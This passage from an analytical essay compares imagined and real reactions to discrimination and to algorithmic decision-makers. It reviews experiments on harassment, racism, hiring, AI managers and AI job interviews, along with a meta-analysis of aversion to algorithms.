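In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine interviewing for a research assistant job with a 32-year-old man who asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether they think it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they would react, not how they should.

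The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed fifty women who responded, without telling them they were in a study. A random half got the three harassing questions, mixed in with ordinary ones. The other half got questions that a separate group of women had rated as about equally surprising but not harassing, such as whether people find the applicant morbid. A hidden camera filmed the interviews, and the women rated their mood afterwards.

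| Response to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Actual (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the problem | 32% | 52% |
| Asked what the question meant | 6% | 20% |
| Asked why he wanted to know, or called it irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Rebuked the interviewer | 12% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported him | 6% | 0% |
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
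| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

*From Woodzicka and LaFrance. Some women responded in several ways.*

Even the 40% who challenged the questions generally did so mildly. Most of them asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, and four in five of those who asked waited until the end, when he invited questions.

Even a sample of 25 is large enough to show that the readers' predictions were badly wrong. If more than about 11% of women would really refuse a question, a group of 25 would include at least one refusal at least 95% of the time. The two groups also differed in more than whether they imagined or attended the interview. The readers were 19 on average and hadn't applied for anything, while the interviewees averaged 22 and presumably wanted the job. These differences may explain some of the gap, but they could hardly explain the whole fall from 68% to zero.

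The figures for fear are harder to compare. The readers seem to have described their feelings in their own words, while the interviewees rated a list of moods, and the 40% includes anyone who reported any fear. People given a list report feelings they might not have mentioned otherwise. But the list should have raised reports of anger too, and the interviewees reported less anger than the readers expected to feel.

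Among the readers, those who expected to feel angrier were somewhat more likely to expect to confront the interviewer (*r* = .23). In the real interviews, women who were more afraid were less likely to confront him (*r* = −.40), and anger had no detectable association with confronting (*r* = .05). With only 25 women, the estimate for anger is too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one among readers. Still, researchers who infer from anger in a vignette that people will protest are assuming a link that was not detected in the real interviews.

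The harassed women also smiled longer than the women asked merely surprising questions, with smiles that moved the mouth but not the muscles around the eyes. Woodzicka and LaFrance interpret this as appeasement. An employer counting complaints would have found none, so an absence of complaints doesn't show that people accept how they were treated.

### A racist remark in a waiting room

Kawakami, Dunn and two colleagues studied bystanders instead of targets in an experiment published in *Science* in 2009. Yong (2009) describes the set-up in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. The team recruited 120 volunteers, none of them black, and placed half of them individually in a room with two actors, one black and one white, posing as fellow participants. The black actor got up to make a phone call and bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then said nothing, complained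 about black people in general, or used a racial slur. When the black actor returned, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their mood, and the volunteer chose one of the other two as a partner for a word task.

The other half of the volunteers, the forecasters, only heard about these events and predicted how they would respond. They expected either racist remark to upset them a great deal, and only 10% to 20% said they would choose the white actor as a partner. Among the volunteers who heard a racist remark in person, 63% chose him, as York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* also reports. If the groups were equal in size, this was about forty people, so the 63% is uncertain by around 15 points either way. They may have had no preference for the white actor, but they clearly didn't avoid him as the forecasters said they would.

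We can learn more about treatment effects from Kawakami's experiment than from the interview study, because the experiment included a condition with no remark. People who heard a racist remark were no more distressed than people who heard nothing, and if anything they were more likely to choose the white actor after a slur. In a vignette experiment with the same conditions, racist remarks would have appeared to cause considerable distress and rejection. The vignette experiment would therefore have misestimated the effect of the remarks, as well as the level of distress and rejection.

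Making the scenario more vivid didn't make people's predictions more accurate. The team showed another group a video of the incident, filmed from the participant's point of view, and only 17% said they would choose the white actor, whereas 73% of the people who were present did so. Telling forecasters that the events were real instead of fictional made no difference either. Showing participants a film of an applicant learning that a biased program has rejected her may therefore do little to reduce hypothetical bias.

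Psychologists disagree about what the people in the room were thinking. Dunn, who studies emotional forecasts, told York University that witnesses may limit their distress by reinterpreting a slur as a joke or a harmless remark. Yong adds that they may simply have been indifferent, or guided by unconscious biases. The Yale Daily News reports a more forgiving explanation from the psychologists Smith and Mackie. They suggest that the forecasters thought of themselves as egalitarians, while those present thought of themselves as research participants who were there to cooperate and get on with the task. If Smith and Mackie are right, the result partly reflects the laboratory setting, and people might react more strongly on a bus or at work.

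Vignettes about algorithmic bias often ask readers how they feel now, which is slightly different from asking for a forecast. In Study 2 by Bigman and colleagues, readers rated how outraged they were at AeonTech, not how outraged they would be if they worked there. Most people also learn about biased software from a written account after someone has investigated, so reading the vignette is quite close to the real experience of reading the news. It is much further from the experience of an applicant whom the software rejects, or of a colleague who watches it happen and has to decide whether to speak up.

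### Checking scenarios against votes and job applications

Other researchers have checked whole vignette experiments against real decisions. These studies cover decision-makers, such as voters and employers, rather than the people who are wronged. They can test whether a survey reveals how much people discriminate, but not whether it reveals how people respond to discrimination.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) found the closest agreement. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, education and country of origin, and voted in secret. They were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than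 otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Because the leaflets contained nearly everything voters knew about most applicants, the researchers could give survey respondents the same information.

In 2014 they drew a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and asked each to make ten decisions about invented applicants. The main analysis used people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Some respondents read about one applicant at a time and others about two together. Each applicant's details appeared either in a paragraph or in a table, and the table format is known as a conjoint design.

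| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, must choose one | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| The same, students and university staff | 7 points | 28 points | – |

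*Difference between survey and referendum in the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics, from Hainmueller and colleagues.*

The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but responses to it showed no significant penalty for any country of origin. The paired table almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made respondents pay more attention. In the single-applicant designs, more respondents accepted every applicant, so their answers couldn't show which applicants they preferred.

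That probably isn't the whole explanation. If everyone who accepted all ten applicants was ignoring their details, 44% of respondents to the paired table were responding to those details, compared with 28% for the single paragraph. The 17-point penalty in the paired table should then shrink to about 11 points in the single paragraph (17 × 0.28 ÷ 0.44), but the penalty there was indistinguishable from zero. People may also find it easier to reject a Turkish applicant when comparison with a second applicant gives them another reason to cite.

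The university sample failed completely, showing no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a sizeable one for Germans and Austrians. Coppock and others had compared MTurk with national samples and found that convenience samples mostly reproduce the effects of other surveys. But two surveys can agree with each other while both differ from what a particular group of voters did, as the university sample differed from the Swiss voters.

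Employers have been much harder to predict. Pager and Quillian (2005) compared what American employers said in a telephone survey with how they treated job applicants with criminal records in a field experiment. Employers who said they were open to hiring ex-offenders did not act accordingly. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) points out that the survey asked how likely employers were to hire the person, whereas the field experiment recorded whether they called the applicant back, which is a smaller commitment.

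Forster and Neugebauer tried to make a fairer comparison. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded who got an invitation to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take an online survey about similar applicants. The 480 employers who completed it each saw eight profiles, each containing a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and chose whom to invite.

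| | Real decisions | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Swiss citizenship** (paired table) | | |
| Applicants rejected | 37% | 21% |
| Penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav origin | 15–19 points | about the same |
| **German apprenticeships** | | |
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Penalty for a Turkish name | 7 points | 0.1 points |
| Effect of having dropped out of college | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5 points |

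*From Hainmueller and colleagues, and Forster and Neugebauer.*

The Swiss survey estimated the effects correctly but not the overall rejection rate. The German survey's overall invitation rate was roughly right but its effects were wrong, so a researcher who had checked only that rate would have concluded that the survey worked well.

### Was the hiring comparison fair?

In *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, Pickett (2025) replied that Forster and Neugebauer's two experiments were too different to compare. The real applications all had satisfactory grades and a middling family background, whereas the survey applicants ranged from weak to strong. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the survey's 3,840 profiles (8%) matched the real applications on grades, background and education. Employers may pay less attention to names when some applicants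 have terrible grades. The survey also used different names and photographs and left out details such as the applicant's reason for moving, and the employers knew that the researchers could identify them. Pickett similarly criticised Pager and Quillian's study because people struggle to remember a detailed description read to them over the telephone.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) answered in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that some differences are unavoidable. Reusing the same applicants would have revealed the earlier deception, and nobody can control which other people apply for a real job. Adjusting for the names and photographs in the survey didn't change its results. They also said they had never dismissed vignettes as a way to study attitudes.

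Pickett is right that the match was looser than "nearly identical", but an imperfect match doesn't have to produce a different answer. The best Swiss survey took place more than ten years after the last referendum, used a table instead of a paragraph, and showed applicants in pairs, whereas voters had judged them one at a time. It still reproduced the main effect. Forster and Neugebauer also cite a study by Wulff and Villadsen (2020), which found ethnic discrimination in a field experiment but not in a survey of an online panel. Three hiring studies with different flaws all found that employers' answers didn't match their conduct, so the details of one set of photographs are unlikely to be the main reason.

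Some of Forster and Neugebauer's checks offer only weak reassurance. In one, they restricted the field experiment to employers who also took the survey, to rule out that less discriminatory employers were more willing to respond. The two sets of results still didn't agree. But with 480 applications split between German and Turkish names, the estimate is uncertain by about nine points either way, which is too imprecise to tell a penalty of seven points from none.

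### Why voters were more predictable than employers

Social desirability does not seem to explain these results, although German employers may not want to admit that they discriminate. Swiss respondents had a similar reason to hide their preferences, and the paired designs still revealed a large penalty. Forster and Neugebauer also separated employers by their general tendency to give flattering answers, and even the most candid third showed no significant penalty for Turkish names. Social desirability also does not explain the result for college dropouts, because employers could legitimately mark them down and did so in the survey, but not in reality.

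Familiarity with the decision doesn't explain the difference between the two studies either. The Swiss respondents had voted in these referendums, and 94% of the German respondents were solely or jointly responsible for choosing apprentices. Inexperience may help explain why the Swiss university sample did so badly, although its members probably also differed from the voters in age and politics.

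The format of the decision seems more important, if "format" means the information people have and not the look of the page. Voting after reading a leaflet is already much like answering a survey question, because the voter reads a few facts and chooses yes or no. A survey can reproduce the documents an employer reads but not the workload, since the employer reads a full application among an unknown number of others, possibly in a hurry, and must then find time for an interview.

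In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior*, Möller and Petzold combine some of these factors in a review of 16 validation studies. They found that vignettes often identify what influences behaviour when the behaviour demands little of people or the social norms about it are weak, even though people overstate how often they would act. When norms are strong and acting demands a lot, as in hiring discrimination, vignettes misstate both how often people act and what influences them. The Swiss votes fit this pattern if the ease of voting offsets the strong norm against discrimination. But they built the framework from studies whose results were already available, so it still needs testing on new ones.

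If the pattern holds, vignettes probably do a poor job of predicting whether people will complain about discrimination. Stated intentions are least reliable when an action is both socially approved and risky, as confronting a discriminatory employer is.

### How imagined reactions go wrong

People can usually tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. *Do We Know What We Enjoy* calls this impact bias. Someone who imagines hearing a slur probably pictures little besides the slur, leaving out the questionnaire, the phone call and the task ahead. They also don't foresee that they might soon explain the remark away. So they predict intense distress, and they base their prediction of how they would act on that distress.

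Impact bias should therefore make people who read a vignette overstate their anger and outrage at discrimination. But they may understate feelings they don't associate with the event, such as fear, which hardly any readers in the harassment study expected to feel.

The exaggeration is often modest. In *Be optimistic or be cautious*, people predicted how they would feel about the outcomes of allocation decisions and later reported how they felt. They overestimated their reaction to a bad outcome by about half a point in two studies (*d* = 0.34 and 0.41). *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* found that when people expected an unpleasant event to make them feel worse than usual, it generally did, but each extra point of expected bad feeling went with only about half a point (0.48) of extra actual bad feeling.

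A constant overestimate would cancel out in comparisons between conditions, but if people exaggerate in proportion to how bad the event seems, they also exaggerate the difference between conditions. If the slope of about one half also applied to outrage at discrimination, which nobody has shown, an imagined gap of 12 points between a human and an algorithm would correspond to a real gap of about 6. In Kawakami's waiting-room study, the slope was close to zero.

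A second problem is that "What would I do?" is hard to answer, so people may answer an easier question instead, such as "What should a person do?" Those who believe a person should speak up may then sincerely report that they would. Woodzicka and LaFrance suspect that vignettes about harassment often measure beliefs about how women could or should respond. They explicitly told participants not to answer this way, but that evidently didn't prevent it.

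Substitution leads people to overstate reactions they approve of, such as condemning bias and refusing to cooperate with it, and to understate those they disapprove of, such as indifference. It could also explain why Forster and Neugebauer got no better results by focusing on candid employers. An employer who sincerely reports what a fair recruiter would do isn't trying to impress anyone, so a scale that measures the wish to impress won't identify them.

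Survey respondents also don't face the consequences of the reactions they report. They can say they would refuse an interviewer's question when no job is at stake, or say they would sue without having to pay a lawyer. Yong doubts that social norms explain Kawakami's result, because they applied to forecasters and witnesses alike. But the forecasters could satisfy the norm just by giving an answer, while the witnesses would have had to snub someone sitting next to them. This difference should inflate reports of any reaction that takes money, time or courage.

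Having nothing at stake can also shrink differences between conditions, because people have less reason to read carefully. The Swiss respondents who accepted every applicant may have been generous or inattentive, and either would lower the rejection rate and hide the penalty for origin. So the same survey could overstate how many people would complain about a biased program and understate how much the bias changes their reaction.

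Finally, someone reading a vignette doesn't feel the social pressure of the real situation. The interviewer in the harassment study controlled access to a job, and most of the women went along with him and kept smiling. Woodzicka and LaFrance compare this with Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people predicted that most participants would defy an order to hurt someone, but most obeyed. Without this pressure, people overestimate how likely they are to confront someone and probably underestimate how afraid they would be.

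Vignettes leave out the social pressure of a real encounter, and this may affect comparisons between humans and algorithms more than the other mechanisms do, because a program can't show disapproval as a person can. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of readers say they would challenge a biased recruiter and 45% say they would challenge biased software. If the recruiter's presence silences most people and the software silences fewer, the real figures might be 10% and 20%, the reverse of the order in the vignette. Applicants may be just as afraid of annoying the company that owns the software, but researchers can't assume that a vignette's errors are the same size for both.

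### When stated and real decisions agree

Hypothetical and real decisions agree in some circumstances. In *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours*, Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020) searched several fields for factors that might affect this agreement and found 27 in 68 articles. Agreement tends to be better when people are certain of their hypothetical answer, and when the task matters to them or interests them. It tends to be worse when the decision depends on forecasting an emotion, on what family and friends would think, or on wanting to look good to the researcher. People answering hypothetical questions also tend to weigh pros and cons more deliberately and to think about the choice in more general terms.

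Most of these articles come from behavioural economics, where researchers typically ask people how much they would pay or which gamble they would take. Hayes and colleagues could not assess how good the evidence for each factor was, and some factors rest on a single study. For example, the finding that older and more educated people were more consistent comes from one study about donations. The finding on certainty is the most useful for vignette studies because it is easy to apply. Researchers can ask participants how sure they are that they would complain, and check whether the result holds among those who are very sure.

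By these criteria, judging whether somebody else's treatment is fair should be one of the easier things to study with invented cases, because people don't have to predict their own feelings or conduct, and an observer has nothing to lose in reality either. *Just Cheap Talk* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) tested this with 1,602 American adults recruited to resemble the population. Participants saw descriptions of two people, including their education, working hours and earnings, and used a slider to divide the pair's total earnings as they thought fair.

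One random group knew that all the people were invented. The other group learned that one of them was real, and that one randomly selected participant's choice would set that person's pay for a month, at between $500 and $5,700. Hufe and Weishaar found that the two groups divided the money in almost the same way, with no significant differences within subgroups of the population, so real consequences do not seem to have changed what people thought was fair. When participants repeated some of the tasks a week later, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.56. The correlation was slightly higher in the group with real stakes, so real consequences seem to have made people a little more consistent.

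The stakes were smaller than they look, however. If about 800 people were in the group with the real worker, each had roughly a 1 in 800 chance of deciding that worker's pay. A participant who thought about those odds might have treated the choice as hypothetical. Participants also had no money of their own at risk, so we can't conclude that people would divide earnings the same way if they had to give up some of their own, or judge a biased system as calmly if it had just cut their pay.

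Even so, the result supports vignette studies that ask observers about fairness, including Lee's hiring story. Lee's participants rated, as observers, how fair it was for an algorithm to review Alex's application, and real stakes might have changed those ratings very little. But when they rated how Alex would feel about it, they were predicting another person's emotions.

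## Do people still rate algorithms below humans when the decision is real?

Real stakes hardly changed how Hufe and Weishaar's participants divided other people's pay. They may matter more to people whose own pay, work or job application depends on an algorithm. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue in *Toward human-centered AI management* that people who only imagine having an AI manager react more negatively than people who get one.

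Two of the faults that Dong and colleagues find in vignettes also came up in the research on harassment: people overestimate their future emotions, and they answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Someone asked how they would feel under an AI manager may instead report how they feel about switching to one, a choice employers rarely offer. Dong and colleagues add that participants with no experience of AI managers rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. People who imagine themselves as subordinates also become warier of others' intentions.

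Dong and colleagues think that case studies of workplaces with AI managers have the opposite bias and make reactions look too favorable. Companies adopt the technology first where it suits the work, and the employees who stay may differ from the wider population. Employees who worry about their jobs may also praise the system in case their employer sees the answers. These studies usually lack a comparable group working under a human.

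### A bonus that depended on the verdict

To avoid both sets of problems, Dong and colleagues ran an experiment on MTurk, which they treated as a workplace instead of a pool of survey respondents. They hired 504 workers to spend about 15 minutes on a 100-question personality test. The workers knew they would get a $1.30 bonus only if they were judged to have taken the test seriously. About half, chosen at random, read that an algorithm in the survey would judge them, and the rest read that a researcher would. Both judges applied the same criteria, such as whether a worker's answers hardly varied. By those criteria, 64% of workers in each group took the test seriously, so the type of judge did not noticeably affect how carefully they worked. It didn't detectably affect their enjoyment, nervousness or sense of choice either.

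The next day, 363 workers came back for the verdict. A random half got the correct one and the other half got the opposite, so some careful workers learned that they had lost the bonus and some careless ones learned that they had won it. (The researchers later paid the careful workers anyway.) Everyone then rated the fairness of the procedure and the result. Careful workers who lost the bonus gave much lower fairness ratings than those who got it, but whether an algorithm or a researcher had judged them made no detectable difference (p = .30). The same was true of careless workers, though less clearly (p = .07). The type of judge also didn't detectably change how careful workers reacted to a wrong verdict.

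The experiment probably rules out a large difference in perceived fairness, but not a small one. Judging by the reported statistics, about 221 of the returning workers were serious. With half of them under each judge, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about ±0.26 standard deviations. Only about 110 serious workers wrongly lost the bonus, and among them the margin is about ±0.37. Bigman and colleagues found an outrage gap of 0.26 in Britain, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size in reactions to a wrong verdict.

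Dong and colleagues contrast this result with their survey of 488 UK citizens, of whom 66% disapproved of AI replacing human managers. Fewer disapproved of AI assistants (34.5%) or co-workers (29.6%). Opposition to AI managers was linked mainly to worries about losing autonomy (*r* = −.46) and having no way to appeal (*r* = −.43), and much less to doubts about the AI's competence. The researchers conclude that the respondents, most of whom had never had an AI manager, had imagined something worse than they would experience.

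That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the two studies differ in more than whether the AI was real. The survey respondents were 47 on average and lived in Britain, while the MTurk workers were 40 on average and did paid online tasks, which software often checks. The survey also asked about replacing managers, which might make people think of lost jobs and years of supervision, while the experiment asked about one verdict on one questionnaire. A person who imagined AI managers accurately could still object to them and not mind that verdict.

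The study needed a vignette group from the same MTurk pool, whose members would read about the same test, bonus and verdict. If *A* and *H* are the average fairness ratings for the algorithm and the human, then:

hypothetical bias in the gap = (*A* − *H* when imagined) − (*A* − *H* when real)

Dong and colleagues measured only the second bracket. Measuring both takes many participants. Even with 100 in each of the four groups, the result would be uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations either way.

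The loss of the 28% of workers who didn't return is a smaller problem. They left before they knew the verdict, and return rates were similar in the algorithm group (73.7%) and the researcher group (70.2%), so the comparison between the groups is probably sound. But the people who most disliked being judged may be missing from both.

Although the money was real, the manager was almost as abstract as in a vignette. Workers never met the researcher or saw the algorithm do anything, so the two conditions differed by little more than a phrase. The errors were also unrelated to group membership, so a careful worker who lost the bonus had no reason to think sex or race was the cause. We therefore can't infer how workers would respond to an algorithm that denied more bonuses to women.

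### A manager who watches

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people from Prolific played Minecraft for three ten-minute rounds, trying to make an iron pickaxe. A manager, shown on screen as a human figure or a robot, followed their progress. After each round, the manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The researchers tested two working AI managers. One applied rules about how quickly players progressed, and the other was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of recorded games.

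| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29¢ | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26¢ | −0.31 (not significant) |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18¢ | 0.00 (not significant) |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 1% | 11¢ | −0.41 |

*From Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues. The fairness differences appear to be in standard deviations.*

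Players under either AI saw the same robot with the same label, but only one of the AIs scored significantly lower than human managers on fairness. The label can't explain that difference. The lower-scoring AI may have seemed less fair because it paid less, made odd judgements, or both. A vignette that mentions only "an AI program" would fit both systems, so readers would have to guess which kind they were judging.

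Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues emphasise that the rule-based AI paid 40% less than human managers without seeming less fair, and they warn of "silent exploitation". But players had little opportunity to notice that they were underpaid. The AI rated 88% of performances as intermediate, and 61% of players had described themselves that way beforehand, so many got the rating they expected. Unlike people in a real workplace, who compare pay, players couldn't talk to one another, so they had no way to learn that players with human managers earned 11 cents more per round.

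Players' responses to disappointing ratings offer better evidence of a muted reaction. Perceived fairness depended strongly on whether the rating matched a player's own assessment when a human manager gave it, but this relationship was significantly weaker under the rule-based AI. This resembles the outrage deficit, and here people were reacting to their own pay. The relationship did not weaken significantly when a human gave ratings with advice from the same AI, which suggests that players were reacting to who appeared to judge them.

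### Choosing an algorithm, then living with its decisions

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) let people in some sessions choose whether an algorithm or another participant would decide how to divide their earnings. They recruited 362 people from the University of Hamburg's participant pool. Most of them earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros and from solving a puzzle, so that their earnings reflected luck, effort and talent. The researchers then matched these players in pairs, and the decision-maker could leave each kind of token where it was, split it equally or give it all to one player. The players went through six rounds with different partners, and their pay, which averaged €9.10, depended on one round drawn at random.

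Players chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. The researchers tested this result as if all 1,152 choices were independent, although each person made six. The result would hold even if everyone had made the same choice in all six rounds, because 63% of roughly 170 people is still significantly more than half.

Once players saw the decisions, they no longer favoured the algorithm. Across all players, human decisions scored 0.17 points higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale (only marginally significant) and 0.12 points higher for fairness (not significant). Some players received both human and algorithmic decisions over the six rounds, and they rated the human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both measures. The paper's abstract describes the decisions as equally fair, which matches the first analysis but not the second.

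The algorithm also made inconsistent decisions more often than the humans did. For each kind of token, it picked an option at random, with probabilities based on what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair. It might therefore split the tokens that a player had earned by effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything, which fits no common principle of fairness. Such inconsistency affected 12% of the algorithm's decisions and 5% of the humans', and it lowered perceived fairness by about 1.4 points. The extra seven percentage points therefore lowered the algorithm's average fairness rating by about 0.1 points (0.07 × 1.4), in addition to the differences above, which already adjust for inconsistency. People affected by an algorithm's decisions respond to how well it works as well as to the fact that it is an algorithm, whereas readers of a vignette usually have only the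 description.

The description may also explain why so many players chose the algorithm. They read that it would produce a fair distribution based on a survey of several hundred people, while the human was an anonymous participant. Players who chose the algorithm may have been trusting several hundred people over one stranger. They might have chosen differently if the human had been an experienced arbitrator.

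Chugunova and Luhan would have reported a preference for algorithms if they had recorded only choices, and equal ratings or mild aversion if they had recorded only ratings. Real stakes don't show which result reflects people's true attitude, because the choices measure whether people would accept the algorithm in advance and the ratings measure how they feel about its decisions afterwards.

### Warehouses and offices

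In the most striking workplace result, workers responded better to an algorithm than to a person. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers collect products from shelves according to "pick lists". A random half of the workers got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm to distribute them, and the other half got them from a person, but the same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Workers who used the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently than the other group. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results.

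Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan cite this experiment as one of the case studies in which people respond well to AI management. But Bai and colleagues assigned workers at random and had a comparison group, so the faults that Dong and colleagues find in case studies can't explain the result of this one.

The size of the effect is less certain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the main experiment had only 50 workers. With 25 in each group and one fairness score per worker, a difference of one standard deviation would be uncertain by about 0.6 standard deviations either way. Both arrangements were new to the workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Having a person hand out the lists may have made them worry about favouritism for the first time. Without a group that kept the old system, we can't tell whether the algorithm made the process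 seem fairer or the human distributor made it seem less fair.

Bai and colleagues also compared their results with a vignette, which the MTurk bonus experiment did not do. They asked more than 200 American MTurk workers to imagine being a warehouse picker and described the same two ways of handing out lists. Although these participants lived in a different country and had no real lists to pick, they also rated the algorithmic process as fairer. A second online experiment had the same result. In Lee's factory vignette, which was also about assigning work, participants rated the algorithm slightly but not significantly lower. The difference between the two vignettes' results suggests that the details of the process can matter more than whether the situation is imagined.

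In another field experiment, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied a company that used AI to assess employees and recommend improvements. The AI's better analysis made employees more productive, but telling them that the feedback came from an AI made them less productive. Aversion to algorithms can evidently survive in a real job and affect how people work. Lee's distinction between mechanical and human tasks may explain the difference from the warehouse experiment better than realism does, since distributing lists is mechanical while assessing someone's work involves judging a person.

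Changes in productivity don't always reflect attitudes. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. With the algorithm, the share of cases completed on time fell by five percentage points. But the lists differed, because managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts. The analysts may have had no objection to the algorithm and received less suitable cases. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same rule in both groups.

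### Job interviews before and after

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan cite two studies of job interviews as further support for their argument. In one, by Acikgoz and colleagues (2020), people expected an interview with an AI to be less fair than one with a human. In the other, by Suen and colleagues (2019), people who had completed a simulated interview felt it was about equally fair whether the interviewer was an AI or a human. Dong and colleagues call this a before-and-after contrast and think that experience helped people revise their expectations. But the two studies used different people, so neither compared people's expectations with their own later experience. Showing that people adapt would require asking the same applicants before and after the interview, or randomly assigning some to be asked before and others after.

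In a much larger experiment with real vacancies, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to an earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), they were also about as likely to accept an offer as applicants interviewed by humans, and the two groups rated the interview and the recruiter similarly. Professional recruiters had forecast worse results from the AI, so experts can also misjudge how well an AI interviewer performs.

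eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI. Support for the AI appears even stronger here than in the Hamburg experiment, though applicants may have chosen it because they could book an AI interview sooner. They also rated the AI as significantly less natural.

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI only asked the questions, and human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. In Lee's vignette, the algorithm had a more threatening role because it chose among applicants with no human involved. The similar ratings in the experiment therefore don't show that Lee's participants exaggerated. Applicants may not mind talking to a machine as long as a person makes the decision.

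Applicants sometimes react strongly to automation in hiring, and ratings collected at the end of an interview would miss those who had already dropped out. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly invited more than 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States to a live online interview, to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, or straight to the next stage. The reported reductions imply that about 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68% when it was live and 40% when they had to record themselves. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, but the gap between live and recorded interviews is much larger, at about 28 points.

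The applicants were avoiding the recorded format, not necessarily an algorithm, because a human would have evaluated some of the recordings. The field experiment measured how many applicants dropped out but gave them no chance to explain why, so Avery and colleagues then ran a vignette experiment with over 600 people who were interested in such jobs. The responses suggested that applicants left because they expected the company to invite more people to recorded interviews, which meant more competition, and because they thought the process was less fair.

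An average can also hide opposite reactions. In an earlier field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that the gap between men's and women's completion rates for a real application narrowed when AI would assess it. Their survey suggests that more women finished because they expected less bias from AI than from a human. Applicants who expect a human to treat them unfairly may prefer an algorithm.

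### Does aversion shrink as studies become more realistic?

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, might answer this question better than comparing a handful of experiments that differ in task, country and year. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) collected 440 effects from experiments on how people respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human (*d* = −0.21). The abstract also reports smaller effects in studies with greater ecological validity, meaning those that more closely resemble real life.

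True effects vary widely around the average of −0.21, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third are above zero, which means they favour AI. It is therefore unsurprising that one field experiment finds aversion and another finds the opposite.

The claim about ecological validity is harder to confirm. It also appears in Zehnle and colleagues' online repository, which contains the data and code. The published results compare studies with and without several features that make an experiment more realistic.

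| Feature | Average *d* with it | Average *d* without it | Difference (95% interval) | Effects with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25) | 67 |
| Choices have real consequences for participants | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | 52 |
| Takes place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.24) | 21 |
| Uses more than text | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) | 43 |
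| Participants not recruited online | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | 184 |

*Averages and standard errors from Zehnle and colleagues; intervals calculated from them. A positive difference means less aversion in the more realistic studies. Some differences don't match the averages exactly because of rounding.*

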